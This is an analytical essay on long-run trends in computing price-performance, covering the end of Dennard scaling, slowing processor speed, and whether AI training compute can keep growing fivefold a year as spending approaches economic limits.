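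*Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023), a post on an internet forum, added a 2023 graphics chip to Kurzweil's chart and argued that the old accelerating curve still held. By then the curve's doubling time was 0.93 years, whereas recent studies had found doubling times of two to three years. The post dismissed those studies as too short because each covered a single technology that would eventually be replaced. Its forecast was that computing per dollar would rise roughly a thousandfold by 2030, compared with tenfold under ordinary exponential growth.

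One new point near the curve is weak support for it, because the chart covers so many orders of magnitude that a tenfold error is hard to see. The curve was also fitted by eye. In the comments, a former chip designer pointed out that the last three 100-fold gains in performance per dollar had taken 6, 9 and 11 years, whereas the intervals should shrink if growth is accelerating. Those figures come from a Wikipedia list that AI Impacts considered unreliable, but the better data show the same trend.

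The evidence since 2000 therefore counts strongly against a lasting law of accelerating growth in computing per dollar. Dividing the record into separate periods describes it better, but does not predict when the next change will come.

In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, Tuomi objected that people had stretched Moore's law far beyond its original assumptions. According to Muehlhauser and Rieber, Kurzweil took Tuomi to be saying that progress was linear. Kurzweil replied that he had used a quarter-MIPS computer costing several million dollars in 1967 and had recently bought a 1,000-MIPS one for $2,000. The comparison shows enormous progress, which Tuomi had not denied, but it cannot show whether the growth was exponential, because curves of many shapes pass through any two points.

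### How far the studies really agree

The headline figures look remarkably consistent:

| Study | Quantity | Period | Annual growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus | Performance per dollar | 1945–2006 | 57% |
| Roberts, original study | Performance per dollar | 1958–1972 | 56% |
| Roberts, updated | Performance per dollar | 1958–1999 | 49% |
| Koomey and colleagues | Speed of one personal computer | 1975–2009 | 59% |
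| Koomey and colleagues | Computations per kilowatt-hour | 1946–2009 | 56% |
| Hilbert and López | Installed capacity | 1986–2007 | 58% |

The six results are not independent. Koomey and colleagues took most of their performance data from Nordhaus, and Hilbert and López used figures from Nordhaus and McCallum. Nordhaus also drew on McCallum for machines up to 2003, so an error in one of these collections could affect several rows of the table.

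Speed and energy efficiency rose together partly because the smaller transistors that made processors faster also use less energy. Koomey and colleagues found that personal computers became much faster while drawing about the same power at full load.

By contrast, the match between the growth rates of single-computer speed and installed capacity looks like a coincidence. Koomey and colleagues estimated that the number of personal computers in use grew by about 19 percent a year between 1985 and 2008. If the typical machine also became 59 percent faster each year, their combined speed should have grown by nearly 90 percent a year. Hilbert and López found 58 percent. The two estimates use different tests and cover different machines, so both could be right, but they would be easier to reconcile if their growth rates were further apart.

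Roberts's original study is the best independent check because it predates the shared collections. He found growth of 56 percent a year for 1958 to 1972, close to Nordhaus's 53 percent for 1955 to 1965 and somewhat above Nordhaus's 44 percent for the following decade. Over the 41 years to 1999, Roberts's updated rate is 49 percent, while Nordhaus's rates for each decade average 57 percent. A long-run average of roughly 50 to 60 percent a year for performance per dollar therefore seems sound, but the data do not support a more precise figure.

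Even a correct average would have been a poor guide to any particular decade. By Nordhaus's figures, a forecast of computing per dollar that assumed 57 percent annual growth would have been too high by a factor of about ten for the ten years after 1975, and too low by a factor of nearly twenty for the ten years after 1985.

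## Why processor speed stopped following the trend

Between 1986 and 2003, the speed of a single processor grew by about 52 percent a year. Extending that rate to 2018 would have predicted almost sixty times the actual speed. The main obstacle was heat. For decades, each new generation of transistors had been smaller and faster than the last and had used less power. In the mid-2000s, power use stopped falling in step with size, and chips could not run much faster without overheating.

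### How shrinking made chips faster

A transistor on a chip is a switch. A voltage on its gate lets current flow through a channel underneath, and when that voltage drops below a threshold, the current almost stops. *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, by Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues at IBM (1974), showed how to make this switch smaller without changing how it behaves. Engineers divide the voltage and every length in the transistor by the same number, and raise the concentration of impurities in the silicon by the same factor. Because voltage and distance shrink together, the electric field inside the transistor stays the same. This method became known as Dennard scaling.

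A typical generation shrank each dimension by 30 percent and took about two years. The other changes follow from that:

| Quantity | How it follows | New value as a multiple of the old |
|---|---|---|
| Length, width and thickness | chosen by the engineers | 0.7 |
| Voltage | chosen by the engineers | 0.7 |
| Area | 0.7 × 0.7 | 0.49 |
| Current | falls with voltage, as resistance is unchanged | 0.7 |
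| Capacitance (charge needed per volt) | area / thickness of the insulator | 0.7 |
| Switching time | capacitance × voltage / current | 0.7 |
| Switching speed | 1 / switching time | 1.43 |
| Power per transistor | voltage × current | 0.49 |
| Power per unit of area | 0.49 / 0.49 | 1 |

The new transistor takes up half the space, switches 43 percent faster and uses half the power. Manufacturers could therefore put twice as many on a chip of the same size and run them all faster without producing more heat.

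Dennard and colleagues tested the recipe by building transistors at two scales, with gate insulators 100 and 20 nanometres thick. After they divided the larger device's voltages and currents by five, the two behaved almost identically. They thought the match was partly luck, and more accurate measurements showed that electrons moved about 10 percent less easily in the smaller device.

Shrinking a chip's components improved the wires less than the transistors they connect. A thinner wire has more resistance, which cancels the benefit of its shorter length, so signals take as long to cross it as before. Markov (2014), in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*, estimated that 50 to 80 percent of the logic gates in high-performance chips did no calculating and only boosted signals along the wires.

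Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years, or grew by 41 percent a year. Switching speed rose by a factor of 1.43 every two years, or 20 percent a year. Together, these raised the number of switching operations a chip could perform each second by almost 70 percent a year (1.41 × 1.20 = 1.69). A single program could not use all of that increase. By Pollack's rule, a rule of thumb among chip designers, doubling the transistors in one processor makes it only about 41 percent faster at the same clock speed. With faster switching included, a single program's speed could grow by about 42 percent a year.

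The actual rate of 52 percent lies between these two figures. Processors work in steps timed by a clock, and clock speeds rose by almost 40 percent a year from 1986 to 2003, twice as fast as Dennard scaling alone would allow. This was partly because designers split each instruction into more and shorter steps, so that less had to happen in each clock cycle. The rest of the growth came from the work done per cycle, which rose by 9 percent a year.

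Running the clock this fast used more power than Dennard's recipe allowed. Manufacturers had also departed from the recipe by keeping the supply voltage at 5 volts through the late 1980s and early 1990s so that chips would work with existing equipment. According to the National Research Council's *Dennard Scaling and Implications* (2012), power per unit of area kept rising even after voltages began to fall. Early chips ran cool enough that this didn't matter, but by the early 2000s manufacturers had no room left for more heat.

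### Why the voltage could not keep falling

No transistor switches off completely. Below the threshold voltage, the current falls exponentially as the gate voltage drops. How steeply it falls depends on temperature, which does not change when the transistor shrinks. At room temperature, the current falls at best by a factor of ten for every 60-millivolt drop in gate voltage.

Suppose a transistor's threshold voltage is 300 millivolts. Scaling it down by 30 percent brings it to 210 millivolts, so with no voltage on its gate, the transistor is 90 millivolts closer to conducting and leaks about 30 times as much current. After three generations of this scaling, it leaks almost 2,000 times as much. A chip with hundreds of millions of transistors would then waste a lot of power while idle.

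Dennard and colleagues had pointed out in 1974 that this part of the transistor's behaviour does not scale. They were worried about memory chips, in which leakage drains the stored charge. They considered cooling the chip in proportion to its size, but that would have disrupted the scaling of the current, and the problem remained for chips meant to work at room temperature.

If the threshold cannot fall, neither can the supply voltage, because a transistor switches quickly only when the supply is well above the threshold. Slides on a report by the National Research Council (2011), an American advisory body, put the lowest practical threshold at 200 to 300 millivolts and the supply at three or more times that, so the supply could not go below about 0.8 to 0.9 volts. This limit applies to fast chips. Markov put the minimum for any working circuit at around 200 millivolts and noted that circuits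 near or below the threshold might use a hundredth of the energy, though they would run more slowly.

The power a transistor uses when it switches is proportional to its capacitance, the square of the voltage and the clock frequency. If the voltage stays fixed, another 30 percent shrink multiplies that power by 0.7 × 1 × 1.43, or 1. Each transistor then uses as much power as before in half the area, so the chip produces twice as much heat per square millimetre. Even if designers hold the clock speed steady, heat per square millimetre still rises by 43 percent.

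Intel ran into this limit in 2004. According to Markov, Intel abruptly cancelled a 4-gigahertz processor (one with four billion clock cycles a second) because the chip would have needed awkward cooling. A blog post, *A look back at single threaded CPU performance* (2012), dates Intel's decision to drop its latest single-core design to May 2004. Industry planners had expected processors to reach 10 gigahertz with 45-nanometre technology, but manufacturers stopped at 3 to 4. Better cooling could have allowed somewhat higher speeds, but the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) judged that processors already used so much power that going further was economically questionable.

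The other way to limit heat is to leave part of the chip idle. Engineers call the idle part dark silicon. At a fixed voltage and clock speed, each generation reduces the share of transistors that can switch at once by 30 percent. Markov warned that 99 percent of the chip would soon have to be dark. With a 30 percent reduction each generation, that would take about 13 generations, or 26 years. It would take half as long if clock speeds kept rising.

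### Why more cores helped only partly

Manufacturers responded by putting several processors, called cores, on one chip. This saves power if each core runs more slowly at a lower voltage. Cutting a core's clock speed and voltage by 20 percent each reduces its power use to 0.8 × 0.8², or 51 percent, of the original. Two such cores use about as much power as the original and can do 1.6 times as much work. But the saving shrinks as the voltage approaches its minimum, and the cores do the extra work only if programmers can divide it between them.

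Amdahl's law gives the limit. If a fraction s of a program's running time on one core consists of steps that must happen one after another, then n cores speed the program up by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s) / n)

If a program runs for 100 minutes on one core and 10 of those minutes cannot be divided among cores, four cores finish the other 90 minutes of work in 22.5 minutes. The whole program then takes 32.5 minutes and runs 3.1 times as fast. With 64 cores it takes 11.4 minutes, a speedup of 8.8, and adding more cores can never bring it below 10 minutes.

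If the number of cores doubles every two years, it grows from one to 64 in 12 years, and this program speeds up by about 20 percent a year. Another 12 years of doubling brings the number to 4,096, but the program gains only 14 percent over those 12 years, or about 1 percent a year.

Amdahl's law describes a job of fixed size. Many users with more cores run a larger job instead, and often only the divisible part grows. If the program above handles 64 times as much divisible work on 64 cores, it still takes 100 minutes but does almost 58 times as much work in total. Gustafson's law describes this kind of scaling, and it explains why multicore chips helped some users far more than others.

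The benchmark suite SPEC publishes one score for how fast a machine finishes a single task and another for how many tasks it completes in a given time. In *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, Coyle and Hampton (2023) found that improvement in the first score slowed around 2005, while the second kept growing at about its old rate until around 2015. Extra cores postponed the slowdown by about ten years for anyone with many separate tasks to run.

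### How wrong the extrapolation was

The best-known record of processor speed is by the computer scientists John Hennessy and David Patterson. Hennessy and Patterson (2019), in *Fundamentals of Quantitative Design and Analysis*, compared processors using SPEC's tests of whole-number arithmetic. They found these rates:

| Period | Annual growth | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1986 | 22% | 3.5 years |
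| 1986–2003 | 52% | 20 months |
| 2003–2011 | 23% | 3.3 years |
| 2011–2015 | under 12% | over 6 years |
| Since 2015 | 3.5% | 20 years |

Someone in 2003 who extended the rate of the previous 17 years to 2018 would have predicted a gain of 1.52¹⁵, or about 530-fold. The recorded rates give

1.23⁸ × 1.12⁴ × 1.035³ = 5.2 × 1.57 × 1.11 = 9.1

The forecast was therefore 58 times too high. At 52 percent a year, processors would have reached the ninefold gain in a little over five years, by 2008. Growth over the 15 years averaged 16 percent a year.

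The true shortfall may have been larger. From 2007, the fastest machines in these tests used software that automatically spreads a program over several cores, so the 23 percent partly reflects the use of extra cores. *A look back at single threaded CPU performance* quotes Bill Dally of the chip maker Nvidia, who had predicted 19 percent a year for a single core and found the real figure was closer to 5. Using 5 percent instead of 23 for the years 2003 to 2011 would cut the total gain to 2.6-fold and make the forecast about 200 times too high.

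The 52 percent was itself exceptional. Hennessy and Patterson attributed the earlier 22 percent largely to better transistors, and the acceleration after 1986 to better designs, such as processors with simpler instructions. They estimated that by 2003 processors were about 25 times as fast as they would have been at the old rate. (Compounding the two rates over 17 years gives a factor of 42.)

Many of these designs relied on carrying out several instructions at once. To do this, a processor has to predict which instructions a program will need next and start on them early. Wrong predictions waste time and energy. In one set of tests, an Intel Core i7 threw away 19 percent of the instructions it carried out. Designers were therefore running out of ways to speed up a single program at about the time they reached the limit on heat.

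Hennessy and Patterson's figures are hard to reconcile with those of Koomey and colleagues, who found that personal computers sped up by 59 percent a year between 1975 and 2009. Hennessy and Patterson's rates average about 36 percent over the same years, which compounds to a total increase almost 200 times smaller. Much of the gap probably comes from the starting points. Hennessy and Patterson measured against the VAX minicomputer, whereas the first personal computers were far less powerful and so had more room to improve.

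### Why the trend lasted so long

Dennard scaling made steady progress physically possible, but companies still had to deliver it on schedule. A new generation of chips needs new manufacturing machines, materials and design software, mostly from different companies, and none of them gains by being ready years before the rest. The industry therefore published a shared plan, the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, which listed the transistor dimensions expected in future years and the obstacles to reaching them. Companies invested to meet these dates because they expected their suppliers and competitors to do the same, so Moore's law held partly because the industry had made it a target.

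A shared target could not overcome the physics of heat, though, and the planners' 10-gigahertz processors never appeared.

Meeting the schedule also took more and more research. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors, estimates that doubling the number of transistors on a chip had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The paper calculates the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of highly skilled workers. An 18-fold rise over some four decades is about 7 percent a year. Anyone who extrapolated Moore's law was therefore also assuming, usually without saying so, that research effort would keep growing.

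Factories also became more expensive. According to a rule of thumb named after the investor Arthur Rock, the cost of a new chip factory doubles every four years, or grows 19 percent a year. At that rate the cost rises about a thousandfold in 40 years, and a company can recover it only by selling far more chips. In 2024 TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips for other companies, put the cost of three planned factories in Arizona at more than $65 billion.

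Most manufacturers gave up trying to keep pace. Hennessy and Patterson counted 19 companies able to make the most advanced logic chips when the first roadmap came out, and only four (GlobalFoundries, Intel, Samsung and TSMC) by the last edition in 2015. With so few rivals left, sharing plans became too difficult, and the group behind the roadmap disbanded. GlobalFoundries stopped trying to make the most advanced chips in 2018.

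### Did computing stop getting cheaper?

For many forecasts, the speed of a single processor matters less than how much calculation a dollar buys. Coyle and Hampton extended Nordhaus's work on this question to 2022 and argued that the cost of computing kept falling rapidly once they counted newer kinds of chip and rented computing.

Their tables label the rates of decline as percentages, but the figures are changes in base-10 logarithms, which makes the falls look smaller than they were. Converted to annual growth, their average for ordinary processors is a rise in performance per dollar of 57 percent a year from 2000 to 2005, 23 percent from 2005 to 2015 and 3 percent from 2015 to 2022.

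Coyle and Hampton's figures for processors show growth dropping from 57 to 23 percent after 2005, which does not support their conclusion that the decline in cost slowed only from the mid-2010s. The 3 percent for the last period is an average of four benchmarks and depends heavily on one of them, which times single tasks in floating-point arithmetic. On that benchmark, the cost of computing rose by 15 percent a year. Without it, performance per dollar grew by about 9 percent a year. Coyle and Hampton suggested that demand from AI and the chip shortages of the pandemic might have pushed prices up.

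Coyle and Hampton's case for continued progress rests mainly on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many simple calculations at once. GPU performance per dollar grew by 21 percent a year after 2015. The effect on computing as a whole depends on the share of the work GPUs do. Coyle and Hampton had no data on that share, so they tried three assumptions. If GPUs did 5 percent of all computing by 2022, overall performance per dollar grew by 4 percent a year after 2015. With a share of 45 percent, based on the world's fastest supercomputers, it grew by 15 percent a year, and with a share of 50 percent, by 21 percent.

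A half-and-half mix improved as fast as GPUs alone because the switch itself added growth, as users moved work from chips that had barely become cheaper to chips that had. This extra growth ends once the switch is complete.

Rented computing also became cheaper. After adjusting for inflation and hardware speed, Coyle and Hampton found that Amazon's British prices fell fastest around late 2013, when a new competitor entered the market, and more slowly afterwards. Competition, rather than better machines, probably caused some of that drop.

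Computing continued to get cheaper after the speed of single processors stalled, but more slowly than the old rate of 60 percent a year. Growth of 21 percent a year multiplies performance per dollar by 17 over 15 years, compared with more than 1,100 at 60 percent a year.

Manufacturers have also continued to fit more transistors on a chip, though more slowly than Moore projected in 1975. By 2018 Intel's processors had roughly a fifteenth of the transistors they would have had if the count had doubled every two years. If the slowdown began in about 2000, the count then grew by around 22 percent a year rather than 41 percent.

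Progress had slowed further by 2025. Late that year TSMC began volume production with a process called N2, a name that no longer refers to any dimension on the chip. TSMC expected it to fit at least 15 percent more transistors into a given area than N3E, which had entered production two years earlier. A 15 percent gain in two years is about 7 percent a year.

Density gains this small do not necessarily make transistors cheaper. Hennessy (2020) had already noted that cost per transistor was falling more slowly, and that even unused transistors cost money. If a new process fits 15 percent more transistors onto each wafer (the silicon disc from which manufacturers cut chips), each transistor gets cheaper only if the cost of the finished wafer rises by less than 15 percent. TSMC does not publish its prices, but press reports in 2025 put the increase for N2 well above that.

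## Why AI computing has grown faster than 60 percent a year

Since 2020, the training compute of the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year, while AI chips have improved by roughly 50 to 60 percent a year. Most of the difference comes from spending, because developers buy more chips every year and run them for longer. Their budgets cannot outgrow the world economy indefinitely. Once their growth slows to that pace, training compute will grow only about as fast as the chips improve.

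### Current growth rates

The most complete current figures come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) and from Epoch AI's data on chip production:

| Quantity | Period | Growth factor per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of leading language models | since 2020 | 5 | 5 months |
| Installed capacity of AI chips | since 2022 | 3.3 | 7 months |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | since 2024 | 2.5 | 9 months |
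| Performance per dollar of AI chips | since 2023 | 1.49 | 21 months |

Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for growth in training compute is fourfold to sixfold a year. Installed capacity has grown faster than sales because it still reflects the boom of 2023, when quarterly sales of computing power were growing about sixfold a year. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in installed capacity will gradually slow to the same rate.

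The estimate for performance per dollar covers 24 types of chip, weighted by how much buyers spent on each. Epoch AI gives it a 90 percent interval of 36 to 66 percent a year, so three years of data are not enough to distinguish it from the old rate of 60 percent. Performance per dollar rose by only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, while most of the money went on one generation of Nvidia chips, the H100 and its variants, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to the next generation, Blackwell. A longer comparison gives the same average. Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip from 2025, offers about 37 times the performance per dollar of the company's P100 from 2016, which is growth of 49 percent a year.

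*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly single chips have become faster. The rate depends on how many bits, or binary digits, the chip uses for each number. Speed doubled every 1.43 years for 16-bit numbers, or 62 percent growth a year, and every 1.67 years for 32-bit numbers, or 51 percent. For the 64-bit numbers common in scientific work, speed grew between 20 and 40 percent a year. The size and speed of the chips' memory each grew by only about 23 percent a year, doubling every 3.3 to 3.4 years.

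Growth in the 16-bit speed of individual Nvidia chips is the closest modern match to the 60 percent rule. Release prices also rose by about 15 percent a year, so 16-bit speed per dollar grew by only roughly 40 percent a year.

Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 16-bit speed grew only 36 percent a year. Del Sozzo and colleagues argued that such studies give too much weight to rarely used chips and treat the circuits Nvidia built specially for AI as a separate category. Their figure describes the chips most AI developers use, but it covers only one manufacturer.

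### How much of the growth comes from spending

Epoch AI split the growth in the training compute of leading models since 2018 into its three factors, and Heffernan, in *The 2030 Compute Landscape*, lists the results. Because the factors multiply, the last column compares their logarithms:

| Source of growth | Factor per year | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.7 | 42% |
| Longer runs | 1.5 | 32% |
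| Faster chips | 1.4 | 26% |

Better chips supplied roughly a quarter of the growth. The rest came from more chips and longer runs, which developers had to pay for. These shares are approximate, because the three factors multiply to about 3.6 a year, less than the factor of 5 a year since 2020.

Training costs lead to a similar answer. According to Epoch AI, they have risen 3.5-fold a year. If compute grew fivefold a year, each dollar bought 5 / 3.5 = 1.43 times as much compute as the year before. Had budgets stayed at their 2020 level, six years of that improvement would have multiplied training compute by about 8.5, but it rose about 10,000-fold.

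Chip sales show the same pattern across 2023 to 2025 as a whole, but not in the later part. In Epoch AI's quarterly data, inflation-adjusted spending on AI chips rose 16-fold, from $3.8 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, while performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold. Almost all of that improvement in performance per dollar came after early 2024, when spending growth had already slowed. Between the first quarter of 2024 and the end of 2025, spending rose 2.7-fold and performance per dollar 2.5-fold, so better chips supplied nearly half of the growth in computing power.

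OpenAI is a useful check because it has disclosed the electrical power its data centres used, which was about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later. Epoch AI estimated that the company's computing power rose about 17-fold over the same period, to the equivalent of 1.7 million H100 chips. The increase in electrical power accounts for a factor of 9.5. The remaining factor of about 1.7, or roughly 32 percent a year, came from chips that do more calculation per watt.

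### Gains that cannot continue indefinitely

Part of the improvement in the chips themselves comes from using fewer bits for each number. With fewer bits, the circuits that multiply numbers are smaller and the chip has less data to move. The numbers are also less exact, but AI models tolerate a lot of rounding. Nvidia added hardware for 16-bit arithmetic in 2016, and its chips since 2024 can also calculate with 4-bit numbers.

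If each halving of the bits per number doubles the speed, going from 32 bits to 4 makes a chip eight times as fast. Only two more halvings are possible, because a number needs at least one bit, so this method could add at most another factor of 4. The loss of accuracy would probably stop developers sooner, since one bit can distinguish only two values.

*AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022) found that, at rental prices, Nvidia's A100 chip from 2020 offered only 5 percent more 32-bit operations per dollar than its 2017 predecessor. But lower precision let Nvidia's newest chips train models two to three times as fast as those from 2017.

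Comparing chips at different precisions can exaggerate progress. Del Sozzo and colleagues objected to "Huang's law", a popular claim about the speed of Nvidia's chips, because it compares the 16-bit speed of old chips with the 4-bit speed of new ones. They found this nearly doubles the apparent rate of progress. Epoch AI's measure of performance per dollar avoids the problem by multiplying each chip's speed by the number of bits in the numbers it processes, so a chip that is twice as fast only because its numbers are half as long shows no gain.

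Nvidia also made its chips faster by specialising and enlarging them. In 2017 it added tensor cores, circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, because this kind of multiplication is most of the work in training a model. More recently its chips reached the largest size that manufacturing machines can print in one go, so each Blackwell chip joins two pieces of silicon. A chip with twice as much silicon can do more work, but it costs more to make.

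Lower profit margins could bring another one-off gain. Google pays its suppliers close to production cost for the chips it designs, and its TPU v6e provides about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. If competition forced Nvidia to cut prices, performance per dollar would jump, but prices cannot stay below cost for long.

The supply of AI chips had a similar head start. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) points out that manufacturers were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. They could quickly move production to AI chips. Once AI chips take up most of the suitable production lines, further growth will depend on new factories.

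Longer training runs, which have added about 40 percent a year to the growth in training compute, will also stop contributing once they reach their most economical length, in about 2027. That growth will then fall from 5-fold to about 3.6-fold a year, even if nothing else changes.

### Why inference capacity grew faster than calculation speed

FLOP/s can understate progress as well as overstate it. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* compares all the AI chips sold by mid-2026 with all those sold by mid-2025. Their combined capacity for inference (running trained models) rose 4.6-fold, but their combined peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic rose only 2.6-fold.

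Much of the gap is due to memory. A language model writes one token, or fragment of a word, at a time. For each token, the chips have to read from memory both the model's internal numbers and the data stored about the conversation. The circuits that do the arithmetic are often idle until this data arrives.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives formulas for a rack of 72 Blackwell chips running Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese model. If 100 people use the rack at once, each supplying 8,000 tokens and receiving 1,000, the formulas give about 920 milliseconds for moving the data and about 150 for the arithmetic. The two can overlap, so the whole job takes about 920 milliseconds. Doubling the chips' FLOP/s would save no time, whereas doubling the speed of their memory would cut the time in half. The arithmetic takes longer than moving the data only with more than about 870 users.

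Epoch AI replaced FLOP/s with an index that also counts memory and communication between chips (Li 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). According to the Russian technology site iXBT (*Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, 2026), the index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when a model works as an agent, with 262,000 tokens of earlier material in memory and about 1,000 new ones to process. By this measure, one GB300 equals eight of Nvidia's older H200 chips. By mid-2026, Blackwell chips supplied about 73 percent of the world's inference capacity but only 50 percent of its peak speed.

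The 4.6-fold rise applies to this task, and the index measures potential rather than actual output. When Epoch AI tested the index on a real model, the GB300 reached only about half the calculated speed. Much of the rise also came from one unusually large improvement, the eightfold increase in inference capacity per chip from the H200 to the GB300. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's next platform to multiply capacity per chip by about 2.2.

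Chips' memory has long improved more slowly than their arithmetic, and Blackwell's faster memory made up part of the difference. At the rates Del Sozzo and colleagues found, ten years of progress make a chip about 127 times as fast at 16-bit arithmetic but improve its memory only eightfold. More recently, the combined memory speed of the world's AI chips has been growing faster than their calculation speed, at 4.1-fold a year compared with 3.4-fold, according to a May 2026 estimate by Epoch AI.

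### How long spending can outgrow the economy

Suppose a training run costs $1 billion today and the cost rises 3.5-fold a year. World output is roughly $120 trillion a year, or 120,000 times as much, so the cost would reach it in ln 120,000 / ln 3.5 = 9.3 years. Economic growth of 3 percent a year would add only about three months.

Nobody would spend all of world output on one model, so the trend has to break well before then. Lohn and Musser noted that the Apollo programme cost 2.2 percent of US output a year, which they put at about $450 billion in today's economy. On this trend, the cost of a run would rise from $1 billion to that level in just under five years. A limit ten times higher would add less than two years.

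Total spending on AI may reach a limit before the cost of the largest training run does. Epoch AI reported that capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year, or nearly 1 percent of world output. Spending on AI chips grew 2.7-fold a year from 2023 to 2025. If total investment grew at that pace, it would pass a tenth of world output in about two and a half years. The cost of the largest training run could keep rising after total spending levelled off, but only by taking a larger share of the total.

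Once spending settles at a fixed share of the economy, training compute can grow only as fast as the economy and performance per dollar together. With economic growth of 3 percent a year, that gives

1.03 × 1.49 = 1.53

or 53 percent a year. Epoch AI's interval for performance per dollar turns this into a range of 40 to 71 percent. Faster economic growth, perhaps driven by AI itself, would not change the result much: if the economy grew by 10 percent a year, training compute would grow by 64 percent.

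At the current rate of fivefold growth a year, training compute increases tenfold in about 17 months. At 53 percent a year, the same increase would take 5.4 years. A forecast that assumes fivefold annual growth for ten years will therefore be far too high if spending levels off halfway. Ten years at the current rate would multiply training compute by almost 10 million, while five years at that rate followed by five at 53 percent would multiply it by about 26,000, which is 370 times less.

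### OpenAI's trend as a test case

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown about 11.5-fold a year. It grew more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image-recognition program, and AlphaGo Zero, which plays the board game Go.

In the original version of its article, which AI Impacts quotes, OpenAI gave Moore's law a doubling time of 18 months and calculated that it would have produced only a 12-fold rise since 2012. OpenAI later changed these figures to two years and a 7-fold rise.

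OpenAI's trend, extended to mid-2025, gives a figure about 900 times higher than the largest known training run. Lohn and Musser calculated that the trend reached about one million petaFLOP/s-days at the end of 2021. A petaFLOP/s-day is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s kept up for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Another three and a half years of growth at 11.5-fold a year gives about 4.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers rarely publish such figures, so larger runs may exist.

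Extrapolating at the old hardware rate of 60 percent a year would also have given far too low a figure. OpenAI trained GPT-3, its largest model of 2020, with 3,640 petaFLOP/s-days, or 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP. Growth at the old rate would have brought that to 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, about 145 times less than Grok 4's training compute. The actual increase from GPT-3 to Grok 4 averaged 4.2-fold a year.

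Less than two months after OpenAI's article, Carey (2018) pointed out in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that the trend would become unaffordable. Lohn and Musser calculated the costs using Google's rental price of about $450 per petaFLOP/s-day. On OpenAI's trend, the largest model would cost $450 million at the end of 2021, $13 billion by May 2023 (as much as the search for the Higgs boson), and more than US GDP in June 2026.

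If performance per dollar doubled every two years, the cost would still pass US output in May 2027, only eleven months later than with no improvement. Chips would run out at about the same time. Lohn and Musser estimated that by the end of 2025, one model would need every AI chip in every data centre for three years. Even if there had been ten times as many chips as they estimated, the trend would have reached this limit only a year later.

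They expected the trend to break within two or three years and suspected it already had, since GPT-3 used less than a fifth of the compute the trend implied for its release date. The trend did break, but growth remained very fast. They also doubted that anyone would soon spend as much on a single model as on the search for the Higgs boson. Developers' total budgets have since reached that scale. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. That money pays for serving customers and running many experiments as well as for training its largest model.

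The early growth was so fast partly because the sums were small. A developer could multiply a budget of a few thousand dollars by ten simply by renting more chips. Epoch AI estimated how the delay grows with the size of the investment:

| What the developer needs | Investment | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
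| A data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| A major upgrade of a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |

Suppose a developer risks ten times as much money only after seeing the results of its previous investment. Its spending can grow 100-fold a year if results take six months, but only 2.5-fold a year if they take two and a half years.

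### What limits the supply of chips

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identified two bottlenecks in AI chip production in 2025: high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips, and advanced packaging, the process that mounts this memory right next to the processor. A finished AI chip needs both, so making more processors alone would not have produced more AI chips.

Epoch AI estimated that a data centre using a gigawatt of power, enough for about a million US homes, takes roughly two years to build. Much of the capacity that opens in 2028 therefore depends on decisions companies make in 2026.

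Financing could become a problem if revenue disappoints. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues reported in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* concerns among economists and investors that technology companies are spending money faster than they can earn it back from AI. Recessions or crashes followed all three of the railway, electrification and internet booms, and companies that had overspent went out of business.

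For now, demand seems strong enough to support more investment. Epoch AI estimated that token use was growing about tenfold a year, while the world's capacity to produce tokens with a given model grew 3.4-fold. Its demand figures are rough because they mix large and small models. A shortage would raise prices, which would help pay for new data centres but also make it more expensive to move chips from serving paying customers to training.

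Sales data show no clear slowdown. Epoch AI found some evidence that growth had slowed further since 2024, but it was not statistically significant and might reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped twice as much computing power as in the quarter before. According to Epoch AI, it shipped about 65 percent more chips, and the chips were also more powerful.

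### Whether growth can continue to 2030

Epoch AI says the trends in training compute, cost and data-centre power "appear set to continue through 2030". One reason to think so is that developers could already train much larger models with the chips they have. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's fleet was equivalent to 1.7 million H100s, each of which can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. If the whole fleet trained one model for 90 days at 40 percent of that speed, it would do about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, ten times as much as the largest known run. But if training compute grew fivefold a year, it would use up that reserve in 17 months.

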